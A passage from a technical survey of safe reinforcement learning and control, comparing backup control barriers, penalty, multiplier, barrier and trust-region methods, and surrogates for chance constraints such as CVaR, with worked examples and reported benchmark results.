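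The theorem applies to the whole predicted path, but the program only checks points 0.05 seconds apart. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the robot travels 10 centimetres between checks, so the margin could fall up to 5 centimetres below the lowest checked value. Safari and Hoagg suggest checking at shorter intervals around the low points.

### Learned backup policies

Reinforcement learning can also produce the backup controller. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which trains two policies. The backup policy learns to reach a small backup set quickly without entering an unsafe state. Inside that set, a simple controller that is proven safe takes over. The task policy then learns to earn reward, and a final layer of the network moves each of its proposed controls to the nearest one that keeps the backup plan safe.

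The backup policy doesn't need to be proven safe. The method simulates it from the current state, and if the simulated path is unsafe, the guarantee doesn't cover that state. A poorly trained backup policy shrinks the set of states the guarantee covers but doesn't make the guarantee false.

Yun and colleagues impose a separate condition at each checked time instead of using a soft minimum, and the backup control always satisfies every condition. For a simulated quadrotor with a ceiling, this gives 110 inequalities, including the actuator limits. Adding two side walls raises the number to 312, but the time per decision rises only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds on a graphics processor. A soft minimum would avoid the extra conditions, but they add little computing time here, where the program has only four unknowns.

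The quadrotor had to stay below a ceiling at 3 metres while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres. With the learned backup policy, it could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one. Its typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres because it could fly closer to the ceiling. All 10,000 test episodes were safe with either backup policy.

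Removing the final layer after training reduced the share of safe episodes to zero. The network had not learned to be safe on its own, which supports Anisimov and colleagues' objection that a filter can hide unsafe behaviour in the policy underneath. Training through the layer still helped performance. When Yun and colleagues added the layer only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse.

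### Improving a plan before correcting it

In Latent Barrier Steering, the method of Zhang and colleagues, the soft minimum only prepares a path for a later correction. A neural network generates the path, and a list of at most four numbers, called a latent, determines what kind of path it is, such as one that passes above or below an obstacle. Steering makes the smallest change to the latent that raises the soft minimum of the waypoint margins fast enough. A corrector then moves individual waypoints out of the unsafe region.

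If an obstacle blocks the whole route, correction alone can make the path safe by pushing each waypoint aside, but may leave it far from the goal. Steering can switch the path to a different route before correction. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a point robot, a robot arm and a maze. They report these results for the last of three obstacle layouts in each setting.

| Method | Safe paths (point, arm, maze) | Paths that reached the goal (point, arm, maze) |
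|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4%, 0%, 53% |
| Steering only | 10%, 10%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 95% |
| Best of 64 random latents, then correction | 100%, 100%, 98% | 0%, 36%, 0% |
| Steering, then correction | 100%, 100%, 100% | 82%, 98%, 93% |

Steering rarely made the soft minimum positive. The median for the point robot rose from −1.03 to −0.08, but 84 to 90 per cent of the episodes in each setting still had a negative value at the end. The corrector therefore still had violations to fix, though much smaller ones. A soft minimum can be a poor objective even when it is useful as a constraint. Choosing the latent with the highest soft minimum out of 64 random ones worked badly, because the paths with the largest margins often did not lead to the goal.

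The cost is time. Steering took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds per path, all of it before the robot moved.

### Which guarantees depend on the model

Containment depends only on the margins. If the obstacle map is right, every state in the merged set is safe, however the robot moves. Latent Barrier Steering gives this kind of guarantee for the planned path, but does not guarantee that the robot can follow it. For the robot arm, the guarantee covers only the tip, so the elbow could still hit something.

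Guarantees that the robot stays inside the safe set depend on the model of its dynamics. Rabiee and Hoagg, Safari and Hoagg, and Yun and colleagues all simulate the robot's future and prove safety for the simulated system. Safari and Hoagg state that their guarantees rely on exact knowledge of the system and its environment. Yun and colleagues assume known dynamics without randomness.

Small errors in the model can use up the margin. Suppose the braking rate in the model is 2 m/s², but the robot manages only 1.6 m/s² on a wet floor. From a speed of 2 m/s, it stops after 1.25 metres instead of 1. A backup plan with 10 centimetres to spare ends in a collision, even though every computed margin was positive.

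The guarantees also depend on how often the control is updated. Rabiee and Hoagg's theorem assumes the control changes continuously, but their program holds each control for a fixed interval, 0.1 seconds for the pendulum. Yun and colleagues' theorem allows for such intervals, but it extends to the motion between updates only if the intervals are short enough.

One remedy is to add a bound on the model's error to the barrier condition. Arenas-Uribe, Seigler and Hoagg (2026), in *Safe Position and Attitude Control for Landing on Small Celestial Bodies*, do this for a spacecraft landing on an asteroid, where estimates of the asteroid's mass are typically off by 10 to 15 per cent. They merge limits on the craft's approach angle, pointing direction, speed, rotation and thrusters into one barrier. They also estimate the unknown part of gravity during the descent and calculate a bound on the estimate's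 error, because an earlier method by Rabiee and Hoagg for merging barriers does not allow for model error. The barrier condition must hold for every error within that bound. The bound shrinks as the estimate improves, so this approach is less cautious than planning for the largest possible error throughout. It still assumes that the error in the gravity model is bounded and changes with position at a bounded rate.

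## Do penalties, multipliers and barriers keep a policy within its limits during training?

A control barrier needs a model of how the robot moves. Without one, a learner has to estimate safety from sampled episodes, and most methods then replace the hard constraint with a limit on average cost. Penalties, learned multipliers, trust regions and log barriers can all bring a policy close to that limit by the end of training. Few guarantee that the policies used during training also meet it, and those that do need a safe initial policy and many more episodes.

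### Limits on expected cost

A Markov decision process is the formal name for the setting of states, actions and rewards in which reinforcement learning takes place. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The margin is d − J_C(π). A positive limit of this kind is still a soft constraint, even if every policy during training meets it.

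Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a crowd, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a detour, which has a reward and cost of 0. If the limit on average cost per episode is 0.1, the best policy takes the shortcut in 10 per cent of episodes. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) points out that a CMDP can require a random policy like this, whereas without constraints some deterministic policy is always optimal. A fixed weight on the cost can't replace the limit, because the robot always takes the shortcut if the weight is below 1 and never takes it if the weight is above 1.

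*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this sensitivity in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a cost weight of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Four methods on one small problem

Penalties, multipliers and barriers behave differently even in a problem with a single parameter θ that is both the reward and the cost. The task is to maximise θ subject to θ ≤ 1, so the solution is θ = 1.

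| Method | Quantity maximised | Where θ settles |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, weight μ | θ − (μ/2) · max(0, θ − 1)² | 1 + 1/μ, always in violation |
| Linear penalty, weight μ > 1 | θ − μ · max(0, θ − 1) | exactly 1 |
| Log barrier, weight η | θ + η log(1 − θ) | 1 − η, always safe |
| Learned multiplier λ | θ − λ(θ − 1), while λ changes | may circle around 1 |

The quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, where the reward still has a slope of 1, so the penalised objective always peaks beyond the limit. With μ = 10, θ settles at 1.1. A larger μ shrinks the violation but requires smaller training steps, because gradient ascent diverges if the step size exceeds 2/μ.

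The slope of the linearly penalised objective changes from 1 to 1 − μ at the limit. The maximum is exactly at the limit if μ is above 1, so the penalty is called exact, but θ grows without bound if μ is below 1. In general, the weight μ has to exceed the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is not known in advance. Gradient ascent with a fixed step size also never settles at the limit. With μ = 5 and a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 whenever it is below the limit and falls by 0.4 whenever it is above, so about one update in five ends in violation.

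The log-barrier objective falls without bound as θ approaches 1, so its maximum is inside the limit, where the reward is η lower than at the limit itself. The barrier keeps θ below 1 only if the steps are small enough. With η = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, the slope is 0.8, and a step size of 1 would move θ to 1.3, where the logarithm is undefined.

With a learned multiplier, each update raises θ by a(1 − λ) and changes λ by a(θ − 1), without letting λ fall below zero. If a = 0.1 and both start at zero, λ is still zero when θ reaches its limit of 1, and θ climbs to about 2.1 before λ is large enough to turn it back. λ keeps rising until θ falls back to the limit, so it pushes θ well below the limit, and the cycle repeats about every 65 updates. Nearly half of the updates leave θ above 1, although its average over a cycle is about 0.94.

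That low average follows from the update rule. Each violation raises λ by a times its size, and slack lowers λ by at most a times its size. The violations minus the slack, summed over training, therefore can't exceed the total rise in λ divided by a. If λ stays bounded, the average excess over K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Many guarantees for primal-dual methods, which adjust a policy and its multiplier together, come from arguments like this. The policy may still exceed the limit repeatedly, as long as it spends enough time below it.

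### Learned multipliers on real policies

In a CMDP, the estimated excess J_C(π) − d drives the multiplier in the same way. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the resulting oscillation with control theory. A multiplier that adds up past violations is an integral controller, and badly tuned integral controllers oscillate. For one simulated robot in the paper, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, as θ and λ do above.

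Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to its rate of change. In the one-dimensional problem, a proportional term of weight 1 lowers the peak from about 2.1 to about 1.6, and the oscillation then dies out. This problem is an extreme case because neither its reward nor its cost has any curvature, which can damp the oscillation on its own. The extra terms still reduced violations considerably on the robots they tested.

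Starting with a large multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on two simple tasks, and the policies stayed within the limit but earned much less reward. They also warn that the multiplier can fall during a quiet period and then be too low when the policy learns something new. The four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. For the same reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing multiplier methods with a hard safety filter.

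Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often such violations happen. They generated a small CMDP with six states, three actions and three constraints, and trained policies for 2,000 updates from simulated human judgments. Although training started from a safe policy, 67 per cent of the primal-dual method's policies broke a constraint, or 69 per cent with noisier judgments. Their own log-barrier method produced no policies that broke a constraint, but it ended further from the best achievable reward. They saw the same pattern when they trained a few parameters of a language model.

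### Why an average over many policies is of little use

A guarantee on the average cost of the policies from training applies to a policy that someone could run, which picks one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the individual costs. For the robot with the shortcut, mixing a policy that never takes it with one that takes it 20 per cent of the time gives an expected cost of 0.1.

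For neural networks, this means storing thousands of networks, some of which break the limit when drawn. Averaging their weights into one network doesn't work, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging the weights of those two networks gives a network whose weights are both 0, so it always returns zero.

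In practice, people deploy the last network, which a guarantee on the average does not cover. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker with a limit on its height. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Its final behaviour therefore depended on when training stopped.

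They use optimistic gradient descent, which replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Their illustrative example is the one-dimensional problem, apart from a shift of both variables and the floor on λ. Ordinary gradient steps spiral outwards on this example, while optimistic steps spiral in to the solution. Both the policy and the multiplier have to use the modified gradient, because changing only one can leave the cycle in place. Their convergence proof treats the policy as a table of how often it visits each state and action, which makes the problem convex. For neural networks, they provide experiments but no proof.

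Later convergence proofs apply to settings closer to neural networks. According to *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), researchers first proved that the last policy converges for known CMDPs, and this year proved it for general parameterised policies trained on sampled gradients. The newer proof requires conditions on those gradients and doesn't cover how the learner should explore. *Last-Iterate Guarantees* addresses that gap.

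Another way to strengthen the guarantee is to bound strong violation, which counts violations without letting slack cancel them. The one-dimensional cycle's total strong violation is large and keeps growing. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that trains with a shrinking safety margin. Its total strong violation stays nearly constant, whereas an earlier method's can grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Like most results of this kind, this result applies to problems small enough to list every state and action.

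### Trust regions and their worst-case bound

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to meet the limit at every update instead of correcting violations afterwards. The difficulty is that nobody knows the cost of a new policy before running it. CPO estimates it from data collected with the current policy π_k and requires

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

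The cost advantage A_C is how much more future cost an action leads to than π_k's usual behaviour in that state. The estimate takes its actions from the new policy but its states from the old one, π_k, and this mismatch causes its error. If the new policy sends the robot down a corridor that the old one never entered, the estimate leaves out any cost incurred there.

CPO limits the mismatch with a trust region, which keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones. Closeness is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it must not exceed a small number δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this problem satisfies

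J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The square in the denominator appears because a small change in behaviour affects which states the policy reaches at every later step.

With common settings, this bound can be too loose to be informative. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, it allows a cost about 1,400 above the limit, even though the discounted total cannot exceed 100 if no step costs more than 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, and training would barely progress. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to a constraint that also covers the spread of costs, and the extended bound depends on γ in the same way.

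Achiam and colleagues also derive a version that allows no excess over the cost limit. It adds a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies to the cost constraint, so every update from a safe policy produces another safe one. They don't use it, because its steps would be too small when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

The practical algorithm departs further from the theorem. It replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, then shortens the proposed step until the constraints hold on sampled estimates. These estimates are noisy, and the bound leaves out sampling error. If the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region would fix it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step meant only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues usually add a buffer by constraining a higher cost that includes a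 predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

Even so, CPO followed the limit closely in the paper's experiments, and almost exactly in the simplest tasks, while the multiplier method overshot and undershot it. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the policy. In the one-dimensional problem, where the straight-line approximation is exact, CPO would stop exactly at 1.

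Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also replace the reward and cost with approximations at each update, using quadratic functions for both, and solve the resulting problem. If no policy satisfies the approximate constraint, they relax it just enough that one does. They prove that the parameters converge to a stationary point of the original problem, where small changes bring no further improvement. Training may start from an unsafe policy, so the proof doesn't show that the policies before convergence are safe.

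### Log barriers for policies

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove safety for every policy during training. Their method, LB-SGD, maximises the reward plus η times the sum of the logarithms of the margins. The gradient of this objective is

∇J + η Σ ∇hᵢ/hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the margin of constraint i. A constraint close to its limit has a small hᵢ and so dominates the gradient.

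The method estimates every margin and gradient from sampled episodes. It chooses a step size by assuming that each margin is at the low end of its confidence range and changes at the fastest rate the data allow. The resulting step uses at most half of any margin. In the one-dimensional problem, one update could move θ from 0.5 to at most 0.75.

Any guarantee that holds from the first episode requires a known safe policy to start from, and this proof requires one that meets every limit by a margin. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a method that learns a model of the environment. If the method's starting policies meet the limit by a margin, then with high probability there is always at least one policy it can treat as safe.

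Near the limits, there must also be some direction in parameter space that improves all the tight constraints at once. Otherwise the constraints can conflict, as the two barriers did for the drone between converging walls. Without this condition, the policy could come within about e^(−1/η) of a limit, or 0.00005 for η = 0.1. Such small margins matter because the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient can grow as the inverse fourth power of the smallest margin, so halving that margin can require 16 times as many episodes.

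When the condition holds, every margin stays above a fixed fraction c of η, but c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, the formula gives a c of about 0.1 for one constraint and 1/8,000 for three.

The proof that LB-SGD also finds a nearly optimal policy relies on an assumption that fails for softmax policies as they become deterministic. This is a problem under hard constraints, which push the probability of unsafe actions towards zero.

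### Four guarantees and what they cost

Ni and Kamgarpour compare their method with earlier ones by sample complexity, the number of samples proven sufficient to get within ε of the best reward. The table leaves out logarithmic factors. A simulator here is a program that can restart the environment from any chosen state and action.

| Guarantee | Method | Samples | Simulator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
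| Average violation at most ε | NPG-PD | ε⁻² | yes |
| Average violation at most ε | PD-NAC | ε⁻⁶ | no |
| Average violation zero | C-NPG-PDA | ε⁻⁴ | no |
| Last policy safe | RPG-PD | ε⁻¹⁴ | yes |
| Every policy safe, with high probability | LB-SGD | ε⁻⁶ | no |

The cycle in the one-dimensional problem shows how weak the average guarantees are. Its average violation is zero, because θ averages less than 1, even though nearly half of its values exceed the limit and some are twice the limit. A safe last policy is enough if training takes place in simulation, but a robot that learns among people needs the guarantee that covers every policy.

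The closest comparison is between C-NPG-PDA and LB-SGD, since neither needs a simulator and they make similar assumptions about the policy. Moving from C-NPG-PDA's zero average violation to LB-SGD's safety throughout training multiplies the bound on samples by ε⁻², which is 100 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether every safe method needs this many more samples or only theirs. These rates are upper bounds, and the constants they omit can matter more than the exponents. For LB-SGD with one constraint, the full bound includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²², or 10²² for γ = 0.9, although other terms can offset part of it.

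Training takes more episodes when the final policy must stay fully within its limit. Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study small CMDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, their method needs about SAH³/ε² episodes. If it must not exceed the limit at all, the method needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the safest policies leave below the limit. For episodes of 100 steps and ζ = 10, the stricter requirement takes 100 times as many episodes.

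Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers each policy that training produces. Some methods also run slightly altered copies of the current policy to test which changes help, and those copies can break a limit even if the policy itself does not. Chen and colleagues extend the proof to these copies by keeping the alterations small compared with the guaranteed margin. The number of sampled trajectories still grows mainly as ε⁻⁶. Because their method learns from yes-or-no human judgments instead of measured costs, it also needs about ε⁻⁸ judgments. Most of this effort goes into measuring the margins, which appear in the denominator of the gradient, so they must be measured more accurately than anything else.

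Log barriers without these precautions are much less reliable. IPO, an earlier method, uses a log barrier with a fixed step size. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 methods, including IPO, on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. At the end of training, IPO's cost exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, reaching 34.7 on one.

### Safe updates without a barrier

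The log barrier gives up some reward even after training has finished, since it settles at 1 − η. RL-SGF, a method from Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, can approach the limit itself from the safe side. Let V(θ) = J_C − d, so that a safe policy has V ≤ 0. Each update looks for a step s that improves the reward and satisfies

αhV(θ) + ∇V(θ) · s + ‖s‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

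where h is a step size and α sets how quickly the policy may use up its margin.

This constraint is a sound surrogate for the true limit. If h is small enough, the quadratic term exceeds any error from the curvature of V, so V(θ + s) is at most V(θ) + ∇V(θ) · s + ‖s‖²/(2h). The constraint keeps this sum at or below (1 − αh)V(θ), so the new policy is safe if αh is below 1 and V(θ) is zero or negative. In the one-dimensional problem with α = 1 and h = 0.1, the first update moves θ from 0 to 0.07. Close to the limit, each update uses up about a tenth of the remaining margin, so θ approaches 1 without crossing it.

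In a real CMDP, the method has to estimate V and the gradients from episodes. With enough episodes, updating a policy that the method estimates to be safe produces another safe policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number of episodes required grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. For a run of 1,000 updates to be safe throughout with 95 per cent probability, δ must be 0.000025 for each update. Each update then requires about three times as many episodes as a single update that only has to be safe with 95 per cent probability.

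RL-SGF guarantees recovery only from small violations. In the one-dimensional problem with α = 1, no step satisfies the constraint when θ is above 1.5, so the update is undefined. The method is also more restricted in how it optimises than a primal-dual method, and its proof guarantees convergence only to a point where no small change helps, which may not be the best policy.

### Recovering from a violation

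If the starting policy is unsafe or the estimates are poor, a method needs a way to bring the policy within its limits. CSPO, from Belouadah and colleagues, keeps a learned multiplier and adds a correction that acts only during a violation. The correction is a quadratic penalty divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. With this scaling, each correction is meant to cover a chosen fraction α of the distance to the limit. Where the cost changes steeply, the policy takes a smaller step and is less likely to overshoot. Changing the units of cost does not change the correction.

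The correction is zero at safe policies, so CSPO has the same candidate solutions as the original problem, whereas with a quadratic penalty alone the policy would settle beyond the limit. But the recovery proof only shows that an update reduces the violation when it is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. In the one-dimensional problem with the multiplier at zero, this threshold is exactly 1/α, the same violation at which the policy would settle under a quadratic penalty of weight α, and the multiplier has to remove any remaining violation.

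The table gives the results of Belouadah and colleagues for six of the 12 methods. The costs are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, with five runs per task and extreme values left out.

| Method | Approach | Tasks above the limit of 25 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | multiplier with scaled correction | 0 of 9 | 24.5 |
| EPO | adaptive penalty | 1 of 9 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO | trust region with barrier | 3 of 9 | 34.8 |
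| PPO-Lag | learned multiplier | 4 of 9 | 30.5 |
| CPPO-PID | multiplier with the terms of Stooke and colleagues | 4 of 9 | 32.7 |
| IPO | log barrier | 8 of 9 | 34.7 |

CPO exceeded the limit on at least four tasks. Several of these excesses are small, and a cost of 25.3 hardly differs from 24.5 given the variation between runs. Of the methods within the limit, CSPO earned the most reward on all four navigation tasks, but on one running task it earned 2,008 while another method earned 2,871 within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues chose different values of α for running and navigation tasks, which may have helped. CSPO still broke the limit during training. On the simulated humanoid, for instance, it took about two to six rounds to recover, depending on how steeply the cost changed.

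Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, modify the log barrier so that it also works outside the limit. At a margin of 1/τ² before the limit, they replace the logarithm with a straight line of slope τ. The penalty therefore starts before a violation, as with an ordinary barrier, but stays finite after one and keeps pushing the policy back. In the one-dimensional problem, θ settles at 1 − 1/τ for any τ above 1, so the method loses as much reward as a log barrier of weight 1/τ. Because the penalty is finite, a large step can cross the limit. Yang and colleagues also state that their method's total violation falls below that of multiplier methods by an amount that grows without bound. That can't be true of every CMDP, because if the limit is so loose that no policy exceeds it, neither method has any violations.

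Proofs about recovery usually bound the total violation. *TRIDENT* (2026), a method for several agents that learn together, takes a trust-region step when the policy is within its limits and a cost-reducing step when it is not. Its theorem allows the total violation to grow with the square root of the number of updates, even though the title describes the method as "provably safe". The average violation per update shrinks towards zero, but the total over a million updates can be ten times the total over 10,000. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a stronger result for small CMDPs. With high probability, its method violates the limits only during an initial phase of bounded length, while it estimates what it needs to know about the environment.

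## What does a limit on average cost or tail risk say about a single episode?

An operator about to start a robot wants to know how likely it is to crash during this run. The limit on failure probability from the first section, known as a chance constraint, requires that an episode contain an unsafe step with probability at most δ. Most of the training methods in the previous section limit an average cost instead, which usually guarantees little about a single episode. Some stricter limits, on averages or on the worst few per cent of episodes, imply the chance constraint and can be easier to train on.

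Even a chance constraint does not restrict which episodes fail. If 5 per cent of episodes start in a narrow alley, a policy that crashes in all of those and in no others meets a 5 per cent limit on crashes.

### From an average to a probability

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much episodes can vary under an average limit. In its example, going left adds one unit each of reward and damage, and going right ends the task. If no episode may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage must stay within 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy earns the same average reward, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 40 reach 20 or more. Wachi and colleagues treat the stricter requirement, that total cost stays within its limit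 with probability 1, as a separate formulation.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its average divided by a, and the average alone cannot guarantee more than this. With an average cost limit of 25, up to a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. The same bound applies to averages over the prompts given to a language model.

The inequality is useful when the cost counts violations. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, it gives the bound from the first section, P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. Requiring E[N] ≤ δ is therefore a sound surrogate for the chance constraint, but a conservative one, because E[N] counts every unsafe step. Ending each episode at its first violation makes P(N ≥ 1) and E[N] equal, but the cost is then as sparse as the original indicator.

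Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much reward this conservatism can cost. For episodes of T + 1 steps, let R_avg be the best reward under E[N] ≤ δ and R_prob the best reward under the chance constraint. Then

R_avg ≤ R_prob ≤ R_avg + λδT/(T + 1).

Here λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the average limit, written as a limit on the fraction of unsafe steps. The upper bound comes from comparing two such limits. The condition E[N] ≤ δ allows an average fraction of δ/(T + 1). A policy that meets the chance constraint has an average fraction of at most δ, since at least 1 − δ of its episodes have no unsafe steps. The multiplier bounds the reward the policy can gain from the difference between the two limits. The proof assumes that the network can represent every policy.

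The gap does not necessarily shrink in proportion to δ, because λ can grow as the limit gets stricter. The bound on the gap shrank as the required safety rose in one navigation task, but showed no clear trend in another with a less flexible policy.

### What discounting takes away

Many algorithms limit a discounted cost, in which an unsafe step at time t counts as γᵗ. An episode with a violation by step T then has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ. If the average discounted cost is at most d, Markov's inequality gives

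P(violation by step T) ≤ d/γᵀ.

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 7.5 per cent at T = 200 and exceeds 100 per cent from T = 459. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because a policy that is unsafe only at step 200, in about 7.5 per cent of its episodes, has an average discounted cost of 0.01.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that discounting is equivalent to ending the episode at a random time. At γ = 0.99, an episode would last 100 steps on average, so a violation at step 200 carries little weight. The paper tightens the limit enough to keep the policy safe with probability 1 − δ up to a chosen horizon.

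The simplest such correction is to set d = δγᵀ. For a 1 per cent limit over 200 steps, d must be about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99. Mestres and colleagues derive the same correction for a cost that divides δ evenly among the steps. Without it, discounting multiplies the guaranteed bound on the failure probability by the average of γ⁻ᵗ over the episode. For 500 steps, the length of their humanoid episodes, this factor is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999 but 30 at γ = 0.99. The error is therefore small only if γ is very close to 1 relative to the episode length. Mestres and colleagues still chose to discount because it worked better in practice.

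### Smooth replacements for the indicator

A count of unsafe steps doesn't measure how close an episode came to failing. Let z be the largest violation in an episode, in metres, which is the negative of the smallest margin. If the robot's deepest overlap with a pillar is 2 centimetres, z is 0.02, and if it clears every pillar by at least 30 centimetres, z is −0.3 or less. The failure indicator is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Any function that is never below this indicator has an average at least as high as the failure probability, so keeping that average at or below δ also keeps the failure probability at or below δ.

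The ordinary sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−kz)), fails this test because it is only 0.5 at z = 0. Suppose 8 of every 100 episodes overlap the pillar very slightly and the rest stay well clear of it. The sigmoid then averages about 0.04, so the policy meets a 5 per cent limit even though 8 per cent of its episodes overlap the pillar. Doubling the sigmoid fixes this, because its value is then at least 1 whenever z is zero or more. Keeping the ordinary sigmoid and halving the limit is equivalent.

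The doubled sigmoid is conservative about near misses. If the robot clears the pillar by the same distance in every episode, that distance must be at least 37 centimetres to meet a 5 per cent limit at k = 10 per metre, and at least 3.7 centimetres at k = 100. At the higher sharpness, however, the sigmoid is nearly flat except close to z = 0, so wide misses and severe collisions provide little gradient for training.

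A hinge, max(0, 1 + z/w), also lies above the indicator. It starts to rise when the margin falls below w, reaches 1 at z = 0 and keeps rising at the same rate. The gradient therefore stays nonzero for severe collisions, but one severe collision can count as much as many slight ones.

Mestres and colleagues use a cost that is smooth only among safe states. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1). A safe step earns a credit of up to δ/(T + 1), which shrinks to zero as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. This cost is never below the corresponding indicator cost, so it is sound apart from the discounting error. A robot that stays exactly at the edge earns no credit, so it can't have any violations, while one that stays well inside the safe set can use almost the whole allowance.

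*Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere, 2026) applies a similar function to the average result of a policy. The paper studies how to reach a target while treating as few people as possible, for example with cash transfers that encourage school attendance. Its penalty is 1 below the target and falls smoothly to 0 at a distance ε above it. The penalty never underestimates the failure indicator, but it is flat below the target, so its gradient doesn't show how to improve a policy that misses the target.

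### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level δ is the mean cost in the worst fraction δ of episodes. Suppose an episode has a positive cost exactly when it breaks the rule. If more than a fraction δ of episodes break the rule, then all of the worst δ have positive costs, so the CVaR is positive. A CVaR of zero or less therefore guarantees the chance constraint, that at most a fraction δ of episodes break the rule.

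A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still fail the CVaR surrogate. Suppose the cost is +1 in 4 of every 100 episodes and −1 in the other 96, with δ = 5 per cent. The failure probability is 4 per cent, which is within the limit. But the worst five episodes include four at +1 and one at −1, so the CVaR is 0.6, above the surrogate's limit of 0. With these costs, a policy passes the surrogate only if it fails in at most 2.5 per cent of episodes. If a failure cost 9 instead of 1, that threshold would drop to 0.5 per cent. This sensitivity to severity may be welcome, but the original chance constraint limits only the probability of failure.

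CVaR is closely related to the hinge. The standard formula for it is

CVaR = min over η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/δ,

where C is the episode's cost. Setting η = −w shows that, for any w above zero, an average hinge of at most δ implies a CVaR of zero or less. Limiting CVaR therefore amounts to using a hinge whose width w is chosen to reject as few policies as possible.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses a stricter surrogate that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode's cost. By Cantelli's inequality, if the limit ℓ is above the mean, the probability that the cost reaches it is at most σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²). To keep this bound to δ = 5 per cent, the mean must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the limit. For δ = 2 per cent, it must be at least 7 standard deviations below.

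The following table applies these surrogates to the example with costs of +1 and −1.

| Surrogate, with δ = 5 per cent | Highest failure rate accepted | Sound in general? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 50% | no |
| Exact failure probability | 5% | yes |
| Ordinary sigmoid, k = 5 | 4.4% | no |
| CVaR at most 0 | 2.5% | yes |
| Doubled sigmoid, k = 5 | 1.9% | yes |
| Cantelli's inequality | 1.3% | yes |

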